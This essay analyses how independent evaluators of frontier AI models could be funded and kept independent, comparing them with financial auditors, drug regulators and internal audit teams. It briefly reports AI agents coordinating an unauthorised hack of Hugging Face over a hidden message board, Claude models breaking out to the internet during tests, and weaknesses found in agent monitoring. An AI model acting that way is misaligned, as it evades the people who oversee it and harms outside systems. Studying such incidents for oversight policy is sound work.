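The PCAOB is a good precedent for collecting the money but a weaker one for spending it, because its levy funds the overseer, while public companies still choose and pay the accountants who audit them. American drug regulation is a closer precedent for the fourth view. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials, but they can't choose a different regulator to decide whether a drug is safe enough to sell.

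Charging companies in advance also removes one reason to want a superficial evaluation, since a company saves nothing if the evaluator does less work. Developers would still have some reason to prefer one, because a thorough evaluation could delay a release. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested central payment directly.

### Public pay

Governments struggle to hire evaluators. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the American centre's $10 million would pay for 33 people and no computing. Three hundred evaluators would cost $90 million, close to the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need. His bill to write the centre into law would give it $20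 million.

Low pay makes hiring harder but evidently not impossible. Transformer describes the American centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Kratsios wants experts to come for "tours of duty", and Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a list of accredited outsiders to call on when they are busy. They also note that more than 70% of the audit staff at the Food and Drug Administration are technical specialists, which suggests that such people do accept government salaries.

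A pooled fund could avoid public pay scales by hiring private evaluators at market rates. Kalkar and colleagues cite salary caps as one reason the body that designates evaluators might be better off outside government. But METR isn't bound by government pay scales and still can't find enough researchers. In the first few years, evaluators might spend much of a new fund's money outbidding each other for the same few hundred people.

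### Political control

A public body is independent of developers, but it may not be independent of politicians. In April the White House removed the American centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

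Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan, first reported by The Information, for three of the centre's senior officials to report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. The White House has since replaced Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

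Both could happen, but prominence is of little use if nobody acts on the evaluations. The centre seems to have tested the technology only days before the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the test results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

The most serious objection to public evaluation is that a government institute can work only for its government, whereas a private evaluator that a developer drops can at least look for another client. Obernolte's bill would help by defining the centre's role in law, so that an administration couldn't quietly take it away, but a president could still choose a director who avoids awkward questions.

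Pooled funding would give evaluators some protection, since they would not need Congress to fund them every year. But Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget, and politicians would presumably appoint that body. If the fund were fully insulated from politics, nobody could correct it if it wasted money or hired bad evaluators. The reserve account is a sensible compromise, because it would let investigations continue for a while after a hostile board cut the budget.

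### A handful of payers

Market concentration makes the government's workload manageable, but it gives each developer more power over whoever evaluates it. The same few companies supply the models, much of the expertise and, for many evaluators, the most attractive future jobs. Stein and colleagues warn that public officials may hope for those jobs too.

Governments also want things from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to a British biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That sum is about three times the annual budget of the AI Security Institute, which will receive none of it. Ministers counting on the credits may not want a public quarrel with the companies providing them.

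Contributors could easily pressure a voluntary fund. If two companies gave $50 million each and four gave $10 million each, the fund would lose more than a third of its income if one of the two biggest contributors left. It would therefore have reason to avoid evaluators that either of them disliked, even if neither complained. A careful legal structure gives some protection from such pressure to Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove content. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust, and trustees must consent before a board member's contract ends early. But the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

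Compulsory payment protects well against this threat, because a company can't leave. The companies can still lobby for a smaller fund, and six companies can organise a campaign much more easily than the thousands of businesses that pay a typical levy. Stein and colleagues recommend combining industry fees with public money, which would at least prevent either source from closing the fund alone. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and separate committees independent of the funders judge the research.

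Dividing the bill fairly among so few companies is also hard. Suppose three developers have AI capital spending of $100 billion, $60 billion and $20 billion, and each needs the same evaluations. If each pays 0.05% of that spending, they pay $50 million, $30 million and $10 million, and the largest can complain that it is paying for its rivals' evaluations. If they instead split the $90 million total equally, each pays $30 million, and the smallest can complain that its bill has tripled.

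A common fund could charge companies by capital spending or by workload, but either basis is open to manipulation. If the charge is based on capital spending, a developer that rents its computing may pay little, while the company that owns the data centres could be charged for models it didn't build. Somebody would also have to decide how much of a data centre serves general-purpose AI. Charging by workload avoids these problems, but it gives a developer a reason to describe a new model as a minor update.

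These disputes involve small sums for the industry. The biggest company in the example would pay $20 million more than under an equal split, or 0.02% of its capital spending. A newcomer would feel the charge more, which is a reason for a sliding scale or an exemption below some threshold. For the leading developers, a crude formula fixed in law is probably better than a fairer one that the fund negotiates with each of them every year, because a company can use those negotiations to bargain over who evaluates it.

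## Does concentrated ownership reduce the demand for auditors?

A levy or a legal mandate matters most if the owners of AI developers would otherwise buy too few audits. The first view implies they will buy few, because a handful of powerful owners can question managers directly. There are too few leading developers to test this statistically, but there is a good deal of evidence on financial audits. Companies whose shares trade on a US stock exchange must hire an auditor, while most private companies can choose whether to. If large owners replace auditors, private companies with few owners should hire auditors less often.

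### Private companies that can choose

Companies with concentrated ownership are less likely to produce audited accounts, although the difference is modest. Lisowsky and Minnis (2020), in *The Silent Majority*, used tax returns to study medium-to-large private US companies. Nearly two-thirds did not produce audited accounts under the standard US accounting rules, known as GAAP. Companies with more dispersed ownership were more likely to produce them, as agency theory predicts, and so were larger companies and those that owed more to outside lenders and suppliers.

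An earlier draft, *Accounting Choices and Capital Allocation* (Lisowsky and Minnis, 2016), describes the method in detail. Companies with at least $10 million of assets must state on a tax form whether an independent accountant audited their accounts and which accounting rules they followed. The researchers analysed 91,410 electronic returns from 2008 to 2010, excluding banks and property companies. They estimated that 37% of all such companies produced audited GAAP accounts. The figure was only 40% among those with both outside debt and dispersed ownership.

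The draft also estimates that size, number of owners, debt, industry and year together explained 18.5% of the variation in whether companies produced audited accounts. Size contributed 8.5 percentage points of that and the number of owners only 2. Most of the effect of the number of owners occurred among companies with fewer than 10, and it flattened out at about 20.

Every leading AI developer has far more than 20 owners, counting employees who hold shares. On this evidence, differences in ownership between developers should hardly affect their demand for audits. But the number of owners is a crude measure of concentration, because a company would count as widely owned even if one person held 99% of the shares and a hundred employees held the rest.

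Changes within companies are more informative. Among companies up to three years old that had no audit, 40% of those that added owners began one in 2009, compared with 15% of those that didn't. For older companies the figures were 6% and 4%. Taking on more debt had no similar effect. Lisowsky and Minnis suggest that young companies use audits to convince new shareholders because they have little history or property to show. Some companies may have hired the auditor first, to prepare for selling shares, but that would also fit this explanation.

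Audit rates also vary by industry. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports in a summary of the research that 62% of companies in the information industry, which includes media and technology, had audited accounts, compared with 25% in agriculture. The leading AI developers are mostly young, are growing fast and depend on software and skilled staff, so they resemble the private companies that buy financial audits most often. They would probably buy financial audits even if no law or stock exchange required it.

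*Private Firms and the Economic Role of Accounting* (Bernard and Sutherland, 2025) reviews the wider research and still cites the 37% figure, but warns that much of the evidence is scattered and dated. Statistical models rarely explain more than a quarter of the variation in private companies' accounting choices. Thousands of companies with dispersed ownership and considerable debt have no audited GAAP accounts, while many smaller, closely held companies with no debt have them.

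A sole owner might pay for an audit because it helps her run the company. *Measurement Matters* (Barrios, Fujiy and colleagues, 2025) found that US manufacturers with a full audit were 10% to 12% more productive than those with no outside check, after allowing for differences in management practices. When companies hired an auditor, productivity did not change in the first year but rose substantially in the second, which suggests that managers learned from the results. Better-run companies may also be more likely to hire auditors, so the audit may not explain the whole difference. Even so, an owner who trusts her managers completely could want an outsider to find their honest mistakes, and an AI developer could want one to find problems its own testers have overlooked.

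Owners may want only light checking. Bernard and Sutherland describe a study of US private companies in which 45% of the annual accounts had a "review", a lighter check than an audit, and only 22% had an audit. A review reduced borrowing costs by 77% as much as an audit did, for about half the fee. The owners of an AI developer might similarly pay for a short test with limited access if it satisfied most of their customers and investors. Paying for such a test would count as demand for outside evaluation, but the test would do little to protect anyone else.

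### The dispute over the tax data

A critic writing under the name W.B. Hur challenged the data behind the central finding about ownership. *Irregularities in "The Silent Majority"* (Hur, 2022) argued that many of the tax returns came from subsidiaries rather than independent companies. Partnerships, for example, must file their own returns even if a larger company controls them. Hur estimated that subsidiaries of public companies could have filed up to 33,219 of the roughly 396,000 partnership returns in the starting data. A subsidiary would often report that it had no audit of its own, even though its parent's auditor had examined its activities. The true audit rate would then be higher than 37%.

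Counting subsidiaries covered by their parents' audits as unaudited could also exaggerate the effect of ownership, because a subsidiary typically has only one or two owners. Suppose 1,000 returns list one or two owners, and 200 of them come from such subsidiaries. If 40% of the 800 independent companies have audits, the data will show 320 audits, a rate of 32%. If 40% of widely owned companies also have audits, the researchers will find a gap of eight percentage points, even though independent companies with one or two owners are audited just as often as widely owned ones.

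The *Journal of Accounting Research*, which published the paper, investigated with the help of two outside experts. Brunet, a blogger who accuses the researchers of fraud, reproduces the editors' letter. The editors found no evidence that the researchers had invented their data or intentionally misrepresented it. But they thought the description of the data could mislead readers, and they found it unclear whether each entity in the sample made its own decisions. They encouraged the researchers to publish a note explaining the problem.

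So it is reasonable to believe that companies with dispersed ownership are more likely to be audited, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The criticism applies less to the result for young companies that added owners, because it comes from tracking the same companies over time, although the comparison group could include some subsidiaries. The 10% to 12% productivity figure comes from a separate survey by the US Census Bureau.

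### Lenders who know the industry

Research on banks tests more directly whether an expert with money at stake can do without an auditor. Philip Berger, Michael Minnis and Andrew Sutherland studied how often banks collected audited accounts from business borrowers. According to Chicago Booth, the rate fell by 2.4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in a bank's exposure to the borrower's industry. When a bank first lent to an industry, it asked for audited accounts over 6% more often than it did for its other loans. Banks took about four and a half years to learn enough about a new industry to ask less often.

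The banks that asked for fewer audited accounts did not lose more on their loans. They seem to have relied on their own knowledge of the industry instead of an auditor's work. But the effect is small, and the study measured how concentrated the banks' lending was rather than who owned the borrowers. Minnis also warned that the risks of concentration eventually exceed the benefits of expertise.

Loan losses are also a narrow test of success. A bank can tell from them whether it missed a borrower's weak finances, but not whether the borrower endangered the public.

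Even expert lenders check less when times are good. Bernard and Sutherland describe research on the American housing boom before 2008, when banks cut their collection of audited accounts from construction companies at nearly twice the rate they did in other industries. Loans for which banks had collected audited accounts before the crash performed better during it, and banks started asking for the accounts again afterwards. If AI investors behave the same way, private checking will be weakest when money is pouring into the industry and will increase only after something goes wrong.

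Technology can also replace audits. Toast makes payment systems for restaurants and lends to restaurants that use them. It can see a borrower's sales as they happen, so it has less need for an accountant to confirm them months later. This works because the payment records contain most of what the lender wants to know.

### When controlling owners want a good auditor

Concentrated ownership solves one agency problem but can create another. A dominant owner can control the managers, but she can also enrich herself at the expense of the smaller shareholders. Investors may refuse to buy minority stakes unless somebody monitors her.

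Joseph Fan and T.J. Wong found in 2005 that East Asian companies whose ownership gave controlling owners more opportunity to exploit small shareholders were more likely to hire one of the big international accounting firms, particularly if they raised money from shareholders often. Some studies of Chinese companies have found the opposite, that powerful owners prefer weaker auditors. These studies cover listed companies, which must hire an auditor, so they measure the quality of the auditor companies choose rather than whether they want an audit at all.

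An example with made-up numbers shows how both results could be right. A founder owns all of a company worth $1,000 million and plans to sell 40% of it. A lenient auditor would miss a scheme in which the founder takes $50 million out of the company, keeps $40 million and spends the other $10 million hiding the scheme. A strict auditor would stop it. Buyers know all this and adjust the price they pay.

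| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the 40% she sells | $400 million | $380 million |
| Value of the 60% she keeps | $600 million | $570 million |
| What she gains from the scheme | $0 | $40 million |
| Her total, if she chooses the auditor before the sale | $1,000 million | $990 million |
| Her total excluding the sale price, if she chooses after the sale | $600 million | $610 million |

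The owner would pay up to $10 million extra for the strict auditor before the sale, and up to the same amount extra for the lenient one afterward, because the buyers can no longer lower the price. Her preference changes even though her stake and character do not. An owner who expects to sell more shares next year will keep the strict auditor, but one who needs no more money may not.

The East Asian companies that kept raising money were in the first position. Some Chinese owners may have been in the second, or may have had investors who paid no more for a better auditor. Interviews with 27 chief executives, finance chiefs and investors at private US companies fit this explanation. According to FEI Daily's *Little Difference Between Private Company, Public Company Audits*, some of the demand for the biggest accounting firms comes from owners who hope to attract a buyer. When the demand comes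 from a regulator, managers tend to be reluctant or look for a cheaper option.

This suggests that AI developers' demand for auditors depends on how soon their owners will need other people's money. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares when they promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had already sold shares to the public in June, made no such promise. Neither did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose parent company can pay for AI out of its profits. This is the pattern the theory predicts, but four companies are too few to prove it, and they differ in many other ways.

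### Who owns and who controls the developers

Of the leading developers, Anthropic has the best recent public information about its ownership. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Financial Express reports that the company's prospectus separates the right to share in profits from the right to make decisions.

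| Holder | Economic stake | Voting power | Other role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven founders | About 10% | 50.1% of general votes through a special share, plus the votes of their ordinary shares | Several run the company |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | No general votes, but it can elect and remove a majority of the board | Protects the company's public mission |
| Amazon | 14.7% | None | Supplies computing |
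| Google | 13.7% | None | Supplies computing and builds rival models |
| Other holders of ordinary shares | Much of the rest | The remaining general votes | Include the investing public |

The seven founders each have one vote on how to use the special share, so four of them could presumably control it. Their combined economic stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Asianet Newsable reports the stakes held by Amazon and Google. Amazon also holds convertible notes, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8%.

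The other developers, except OpenAI, also have concentrated control. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Benzinga, and Elon Musk has special voting shares in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a narrow majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, through shares with ten votes each. No founder controls OpenAI through shares. When it reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received a stake of about 26% and Microsoft received about 27%, and the foundation kept the right to appoint the board. Later funding rounds have probably reduced both stakes.

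The argument that owners can replace auditors works best when whoever controls the company also bears most of its gains and losses. Anthropic's founders control the company, but together they lose only about 10 cents of every dollar it wastes, and each loses less than two cents. Agency theory therefore predicts that Anthropic's other shareholders will want more independent checking than they would if the founders' share of the equity matched their share of the votes.

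The trust, by contrast, has power over the board but no money at stake, so by Edmans and Holderness's rule it has no financial reason to monitor anything. But it exists to consider more than money, and it is supposed to have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. Five people cannot test frontier models themselves, so if they take the job seriously, they would have a use for an outside evaluator's report. They could also replace directors who ignored it.

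### What a stock-market listing changes

Listing shares on a stock exchange makes a financial audit compulsory and more expensive. Bernard and Sutherland cite a comparison of US companies with publicly traded debt. Those that also had publicly traded shares paid their auditors about 20% more, probably because auditors of such companies face a greater risk of lawsuits.

No exchange requires a similar check on safety. Anthropic's audit committee consists entirely of independent directors, but such committees usually oversee the accounts. According to The Paypers, the prospectus warned investors that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight mechanisms, risks that financial auditors don't test for.

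The theories differ on whether a listing will lead to voluntary safety audits. Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts more audits, but only if buyers pay more for a careful company. Anthropic sold its shares for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, even though buyers would have little control over the company. Estimates of its value had fallen sharply during the autumn, but The Paypers links those falls to a company briefing on its finances and a drop in technology shares. The share price and the earlier falls are weak evidence that investors ignored safety, because Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators and investors may have taken that into account.

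The theory of large shareholders predicts that investors will do less private checking after a company lists, because they can sell their shares instead of helping to fix problems. US rules also generally forbid listed companies from giving important information to favoured investors who are free to trade on it. A large shareholder can still receive such information if it agrees to keep it secret, but it may then be unable to sell its shares for a while, so some investors will prefer not to know. An independent evaluator that published its findings would avoid this problem, because every investor would learn them at the same time.

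If unravelling works, a stock market listing should lead to more safety audits, because it makes companies easier to compare. OpenAI may list as early as 2027. If evaluators have published useful reports on only one of OpenAI and Anthropic by then, investors could ask why the other has nothing similar. This requires investors to care about the answer. They would probably care about accidents that could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a shutdown ordered by the government, and care less about accidents that mostly harmed other people.

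A listing also affects what companies are willing to say. On the first day of trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders in a listed US company can sue over false statements that mislead them about something important. That gives the company a reason either to have specific safety claims checked before it publishes them or to make vaguer claims, which is cheaper. A broad promise to be careful is hard to prove false, so the threat of lawsuits alone will probably lead to fewer safety audits than one might hope.

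### Shareholders who are also suppliers

Amazon and Google are the shareholders most likely to have both the expertise and the money to check Anthropic's safety themselves. They run huge computing businesses and employ many AI specialists. They also have large investments at risk. Asianet Newsable calculates that each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion and Google's by about $1.8 billion.

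Whether that would justify paying for a safety audit depends on how much an accident would cost Anthropic. The $8 million audit in the earlier example reduces the probability of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. If the accident would cost Anthropic $10 billion, the audit is worth $10 million to the company and only about $1.5 million to Amazon. But Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, not counting shares it has yet to issue to staff and others. If the accident would wipe out a tenth of that, the audit is worth $130 million to the company and about $19 million to Amazon, which would gain even if it paid the whole fee.

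Amazon and Google also sell computing to Anthropic, which gives them a reason to oppose delays that would benefit them as shareholders. The Korea Times puts Anthropic's computing commitments to partners including these two companies at nearly $900 billion. Suppose an evaluator recommends a delay that would save Anthropic's shareholders $5 billion in avoided risk. Amazon's share of that is $735 million. If the delay also cost Amazon $1 billion in profit from selling computing, Amazon would lose $265 million overall, while shareholders who sell nothing to Anthropic would still want the delay.

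Bad news would also hurt the suppliers' own reported profits. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from raising the estimated value of its stake after a funding round, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon has good reason to want to know about a serious fault, but much less reason to want it made public.

It is also unclear whether the suppliers could find one. Their shares carry no votes, so they cannot threaten to replace the directors if Anthropic refuses to answer questions. They own many of the machines that Anthropic uses and can see how much computing it does, but that does not reveal whether a model deceives its testers. Toast is better placed because it can see a restaurant's sales, which is what it wants to know as a lender. Anthropic would also be unwise to show Google its best unreleased model, because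 Google makes a competing one, Gemini.

Other suppliers have similar conflicts. AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC joined Google in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Broadcom also carries a risk more like a lender's. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it. A guarantor can lose a lot if the customer stops paying and gains little if the customer does very well, so it should be more cautious than an ordinary shareholder. But it mainly needs to know whether Anthropic can keep up the payments, and whether someone else would lease the chips if it couldn't.

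An independent evaluator could give the suppliers access to information, but it wouldn't change their motives. Anthropic could show an evaluator what it would never show Google, and the evaluator could tell all the large shareholders whether it had found a serious problem without revealing how the model works. The shareholders could split the fee, much as Diamond's 10,000 lenders save money by having one bank monitor for them. Large owners would then create demand for outside evaluation rather than substitute for it. They would still be buying it to protect their investment, and might well insist that the report stay private.

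## Does in-house expertise replace outside evaluation?

Anthropic's biggest shareholders might want an outsider to look for serious problems, but its managers could reply that the company's own safety staff know the models better. Accounting researchers have studied a similar choice, because most large companies employ internal auditors and pay an outside accounting firm. If internal auditors do the same job as outside ones, companies with stronger internal teams should spend less on the outside firm.

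### Internal auditors and outside fees

In *The Contribution of Internal Audit as a Determinant of External Audit Fees*, Felix, Gramling and Maletta (2001) surveyed both the internal and outside auditors of large American companies. They found that outside fees were lower where internal auditors contributed more to the yearly audit. If an internal auditor has already tested the payroll system properly, the outside firm has less testing to do.

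Carey, Simnett and Tanewski (2000), in *Voluntary Demand for Internal and External Auditing by Family Businesses*, studied Australian companies that could choose whether to have internal or external audits. These owners also seemed to treat the two as substitutes. AI developers can choose too, at least until the Illinois audit requirement begins in 2028. The comparison is limited, though, because a family that audits its own business mostly wants to know whether the figures are right, and errors in them harm few people outside the business.

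Other researchers found that internal and external auditing rise together. *Relation between External Audit Fees, Audit Committee Characteristics and Internal Audit* (Goodwin-Stewart and Kent, 2006) found that Australian listed companies that used internal audit more also paid higher external audit fees. *Evidence on the Impact of Internal Control and Corporate Governance on Audit Fees* (Hay, Knechel and Ling, 2008) found the same pattern in New Zealand. One explanation is that companies that worry about mistakes spend more on every kind of checking.

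Made-up numbers show how both findings could be right. Suppose outside auditors charge $300 an hour.

| Company | Audit work the board wants | Hours its own auditors take over | Outside fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal auditors | 1,000 hours | 0 | $300,000 |
| Internal auditors, same board | 1,000 hours | 200 | $240,000 |
| Internal auditors, more cautious board | 1,500 hours | 200 | $390,000 |

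The internal team saves its company $60,000 in both lower rows. But the cautious company still pays $90,000 more than the company with no internal auditors, because its board wants a bigger audit. Felix and colleagues looked at how much internal auditors contributed to the outside audit, so they probably measured the saving. The other two studies looked at how much companies used internal audit in general, which also depends on how cautious the board is.

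Fees are a poor guide to AI developers' demand for outside evaluation, because METR doesn't charge developers. They do have to provide staff time and access, and they risk embarrassment. Still, the leading developers behave more like the cautious company in the table than like the Australian families. Anthropic released its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with two reviews, one from inside the company and one from METR. Anthropic had plenty of staff who could judge the report, but it wanted METR's opinion as well.

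An outside evaluator could help a company with in-house expertise by finding something new, making the company's claims more believable, or putting pressure on its staff to look harder and report what they find. In-house expertise can replace some of these benefits much better than others.

### Finding something new

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several weaknesses that were new to the company. METR reports a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses in three weeks. It is striking that one or two outsiders found these weaknesses so quickly, because Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the strongest safety teams in the industry.

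This doesn't prove that the outsiders were more skilled. Anyone who spends three weeks attacking complicated software will probably find something, and an employee would have started with more knowledge. Perhaps neither company had assigned anyone to the job for that long, or perhaps their staff had tried and missed what the outsiders found. A company could fix a lack of time by hiring, but more staff of the same kind would help less if those who built the system shared its designers' blind spots.

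The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in is harder to judge. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They wanted to form their own view of why OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data.

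Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside analysis by METR and Redwood was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own account, published the same day, was 37. Length is a poor measure of quality, and the two groups did different jobs. OpenAI reconstructed what its agents did and why its safeguards failed, with help from the security company CrowdStrike, while METR and Redwood focused on how the agents behaved and reasoned. OpenAI acknowledged that the outside work had informed its own. This looks more like two teams helping each other than one replacing the other, although the outsiders depended on OpenAI for nearly all their evidence.

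Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups on a much larger scale in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, using 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 183 evaluations that appeared after release. The later evaluations covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups of people more broadly and rigorously than the developers' reports did. Developers' reporting was sparse, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact.

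That comparison is partly unfair to the developers. Someone who writes a paper on bias has already decided to examine bias, while a release report has to cover everything about a model. A developer may also test for more than it publishes. But Reuel and colleagues also found that only developers can report authoritatively on some subjects, including where their training data came from and how much their models cost. In interviews, developers said they often gave these disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. So neither developers nor outside evaluators can do the whole job, and developers leave parts of their share undone for lack of motive rather than skill.

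Some faults also fall outside the subjects that either group usually tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters Anthropic had built to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon didn't run on conversations with its contractors. Testing the filters would not have exposed the fault, because they may have worked perfectly wherever they ran. Finding it required checking whether the filters ran on every conversation.

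Auditors of computer systems routinely ask such questions. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of a model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Model audits need rare specialists. Audits of the surrounding systems can use existing computer security skills, and audits of decision-making use decades-old methods. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was checking the organisation as a whole. A developer could probably build a good internal team for this work more easily than for model testing, because it could hire from banks and accounting firms.

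### Being believed

In-house skill does much less for a developer's credibility. Suppose readers think there is an 80% chance that a developer's models are safe. If the models were unsafe, they think the company would still publish a reassuring report 75% of the time. A safe company always publishes one. After reading a reassuring report, they should put the chance that the models are safe at

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 84%

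The report has hardly changed their minds. If they instead read a review by an outsider who would wrongly reassure them only 25% of the time, the chance rises to about 94%. Hiring better testers would not help the company much if readers doubt its willingness to publish bad news rather than its ability to find it. Brundage and colleagues think such doubts are reasonable, given how often companies in other industries have let the public down when they checked themselves.

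METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outsider can add even when it agrees with the company. METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later report on the risks of automating more AI research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in response.

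In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of another risk, catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend), from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They had less faith in its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

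A reader who saw only the word "low" would not have known why the risk was low. Good safeguards may keep it low as models improve, but if it is low because the models are weak, it will probably rise with the next few releases. Some of Anthropic's staff surely understood the difference, but readers had no way to tell whether the company had chosen the more comfortable explanation.

The review was also limited because the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, without the broader access that Anthropic later promised evaluators. They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

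METR had much more information for its next assessment. It analysed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that he had reached many of the same conclusions and that the company would publish its own analysis.

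If insiders already believed this, METR had told them little new. But investors were about to buy Anthropic's shares, and the public was arguing about whether to slow AI down. Both groups had more reason to trust the estimate from METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but went further than the company in thinking that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

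All of this depends on readers trusting METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

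METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, and published disagreements like this are some evidence that it isn't only trying to please the company. Yet METR agreed with the headline conclusion in both of its autumn reviews, and a sceptic could say that an evaluator can safely criticise the reasoning as long as it accepts the conclusion. Readers can't settle the question by checking the evidence themselves, because much of it is secret. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without intending an insult, for the way an assessor turns private evidence into a conclusion it can share. Readers have reason to trust that conclusion only as far as the assessor's reputation warrants.

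### Making insiders look harder

An outside evaluator can improve safety before it examines anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three of its four break-ins. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this set contained the fourth break-in, which dated from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

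Anthropic's own employees found the fourth case before METR had read the transcripts. They might have found it eventually without METR, but in July they evidently thought they had finished. Preparing for METR's visit gave them a reason to go through the records again. Much the same thing happened with the first sabotage report in 2025. METR asked for more evidence, Anthropic's staff supplied it, and both the company's report and METR's review went through several revisions.

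This effect could be large. In the earlier worked example, half of an internal team's findings never reached anyone who could act on them. If the prospect of an outside audit raised the share that did from a half to three-quarters, the chance of an accident would fall by another 0.02 percentage points, as much as it fell when an outside audit was added to a team that reported everything.

A company can create some of this pressure for itself. An internal audit team that reports directly to the board gives a worried tester a way around her manager, and it can repeat its checks every month. This works if the board wants to hear bad news, but less well if the founders dominate the board. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier research describing independence as difficult to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Internal auditors also have more to lose than outside evaluators if they annoy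 the chief executive, since they risk their jobs rather than a client.

Outside evaluators need some power to keep up the pressure on a company. If staff learn that an evaluator never asks awkward questions, they will stop preparing for its visits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators take unresolved concerns to the company's board or a similar body, and that the company name a senior employee accountable for its response. This also strengthens the internal safety team, because its members can tell their managers that an outsider will ask the same question next month.

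### The shortage of people

A developer that wants both an internal team and outside evaluators must draw them from the same small group of people. Someone who can find out why a leading model deceives its testers can probably also help train a better one. METR and Redwood supplied everyone for both the August investigation and the October exercise at OpenAI, which suggests that few organisations can do this kind of work.

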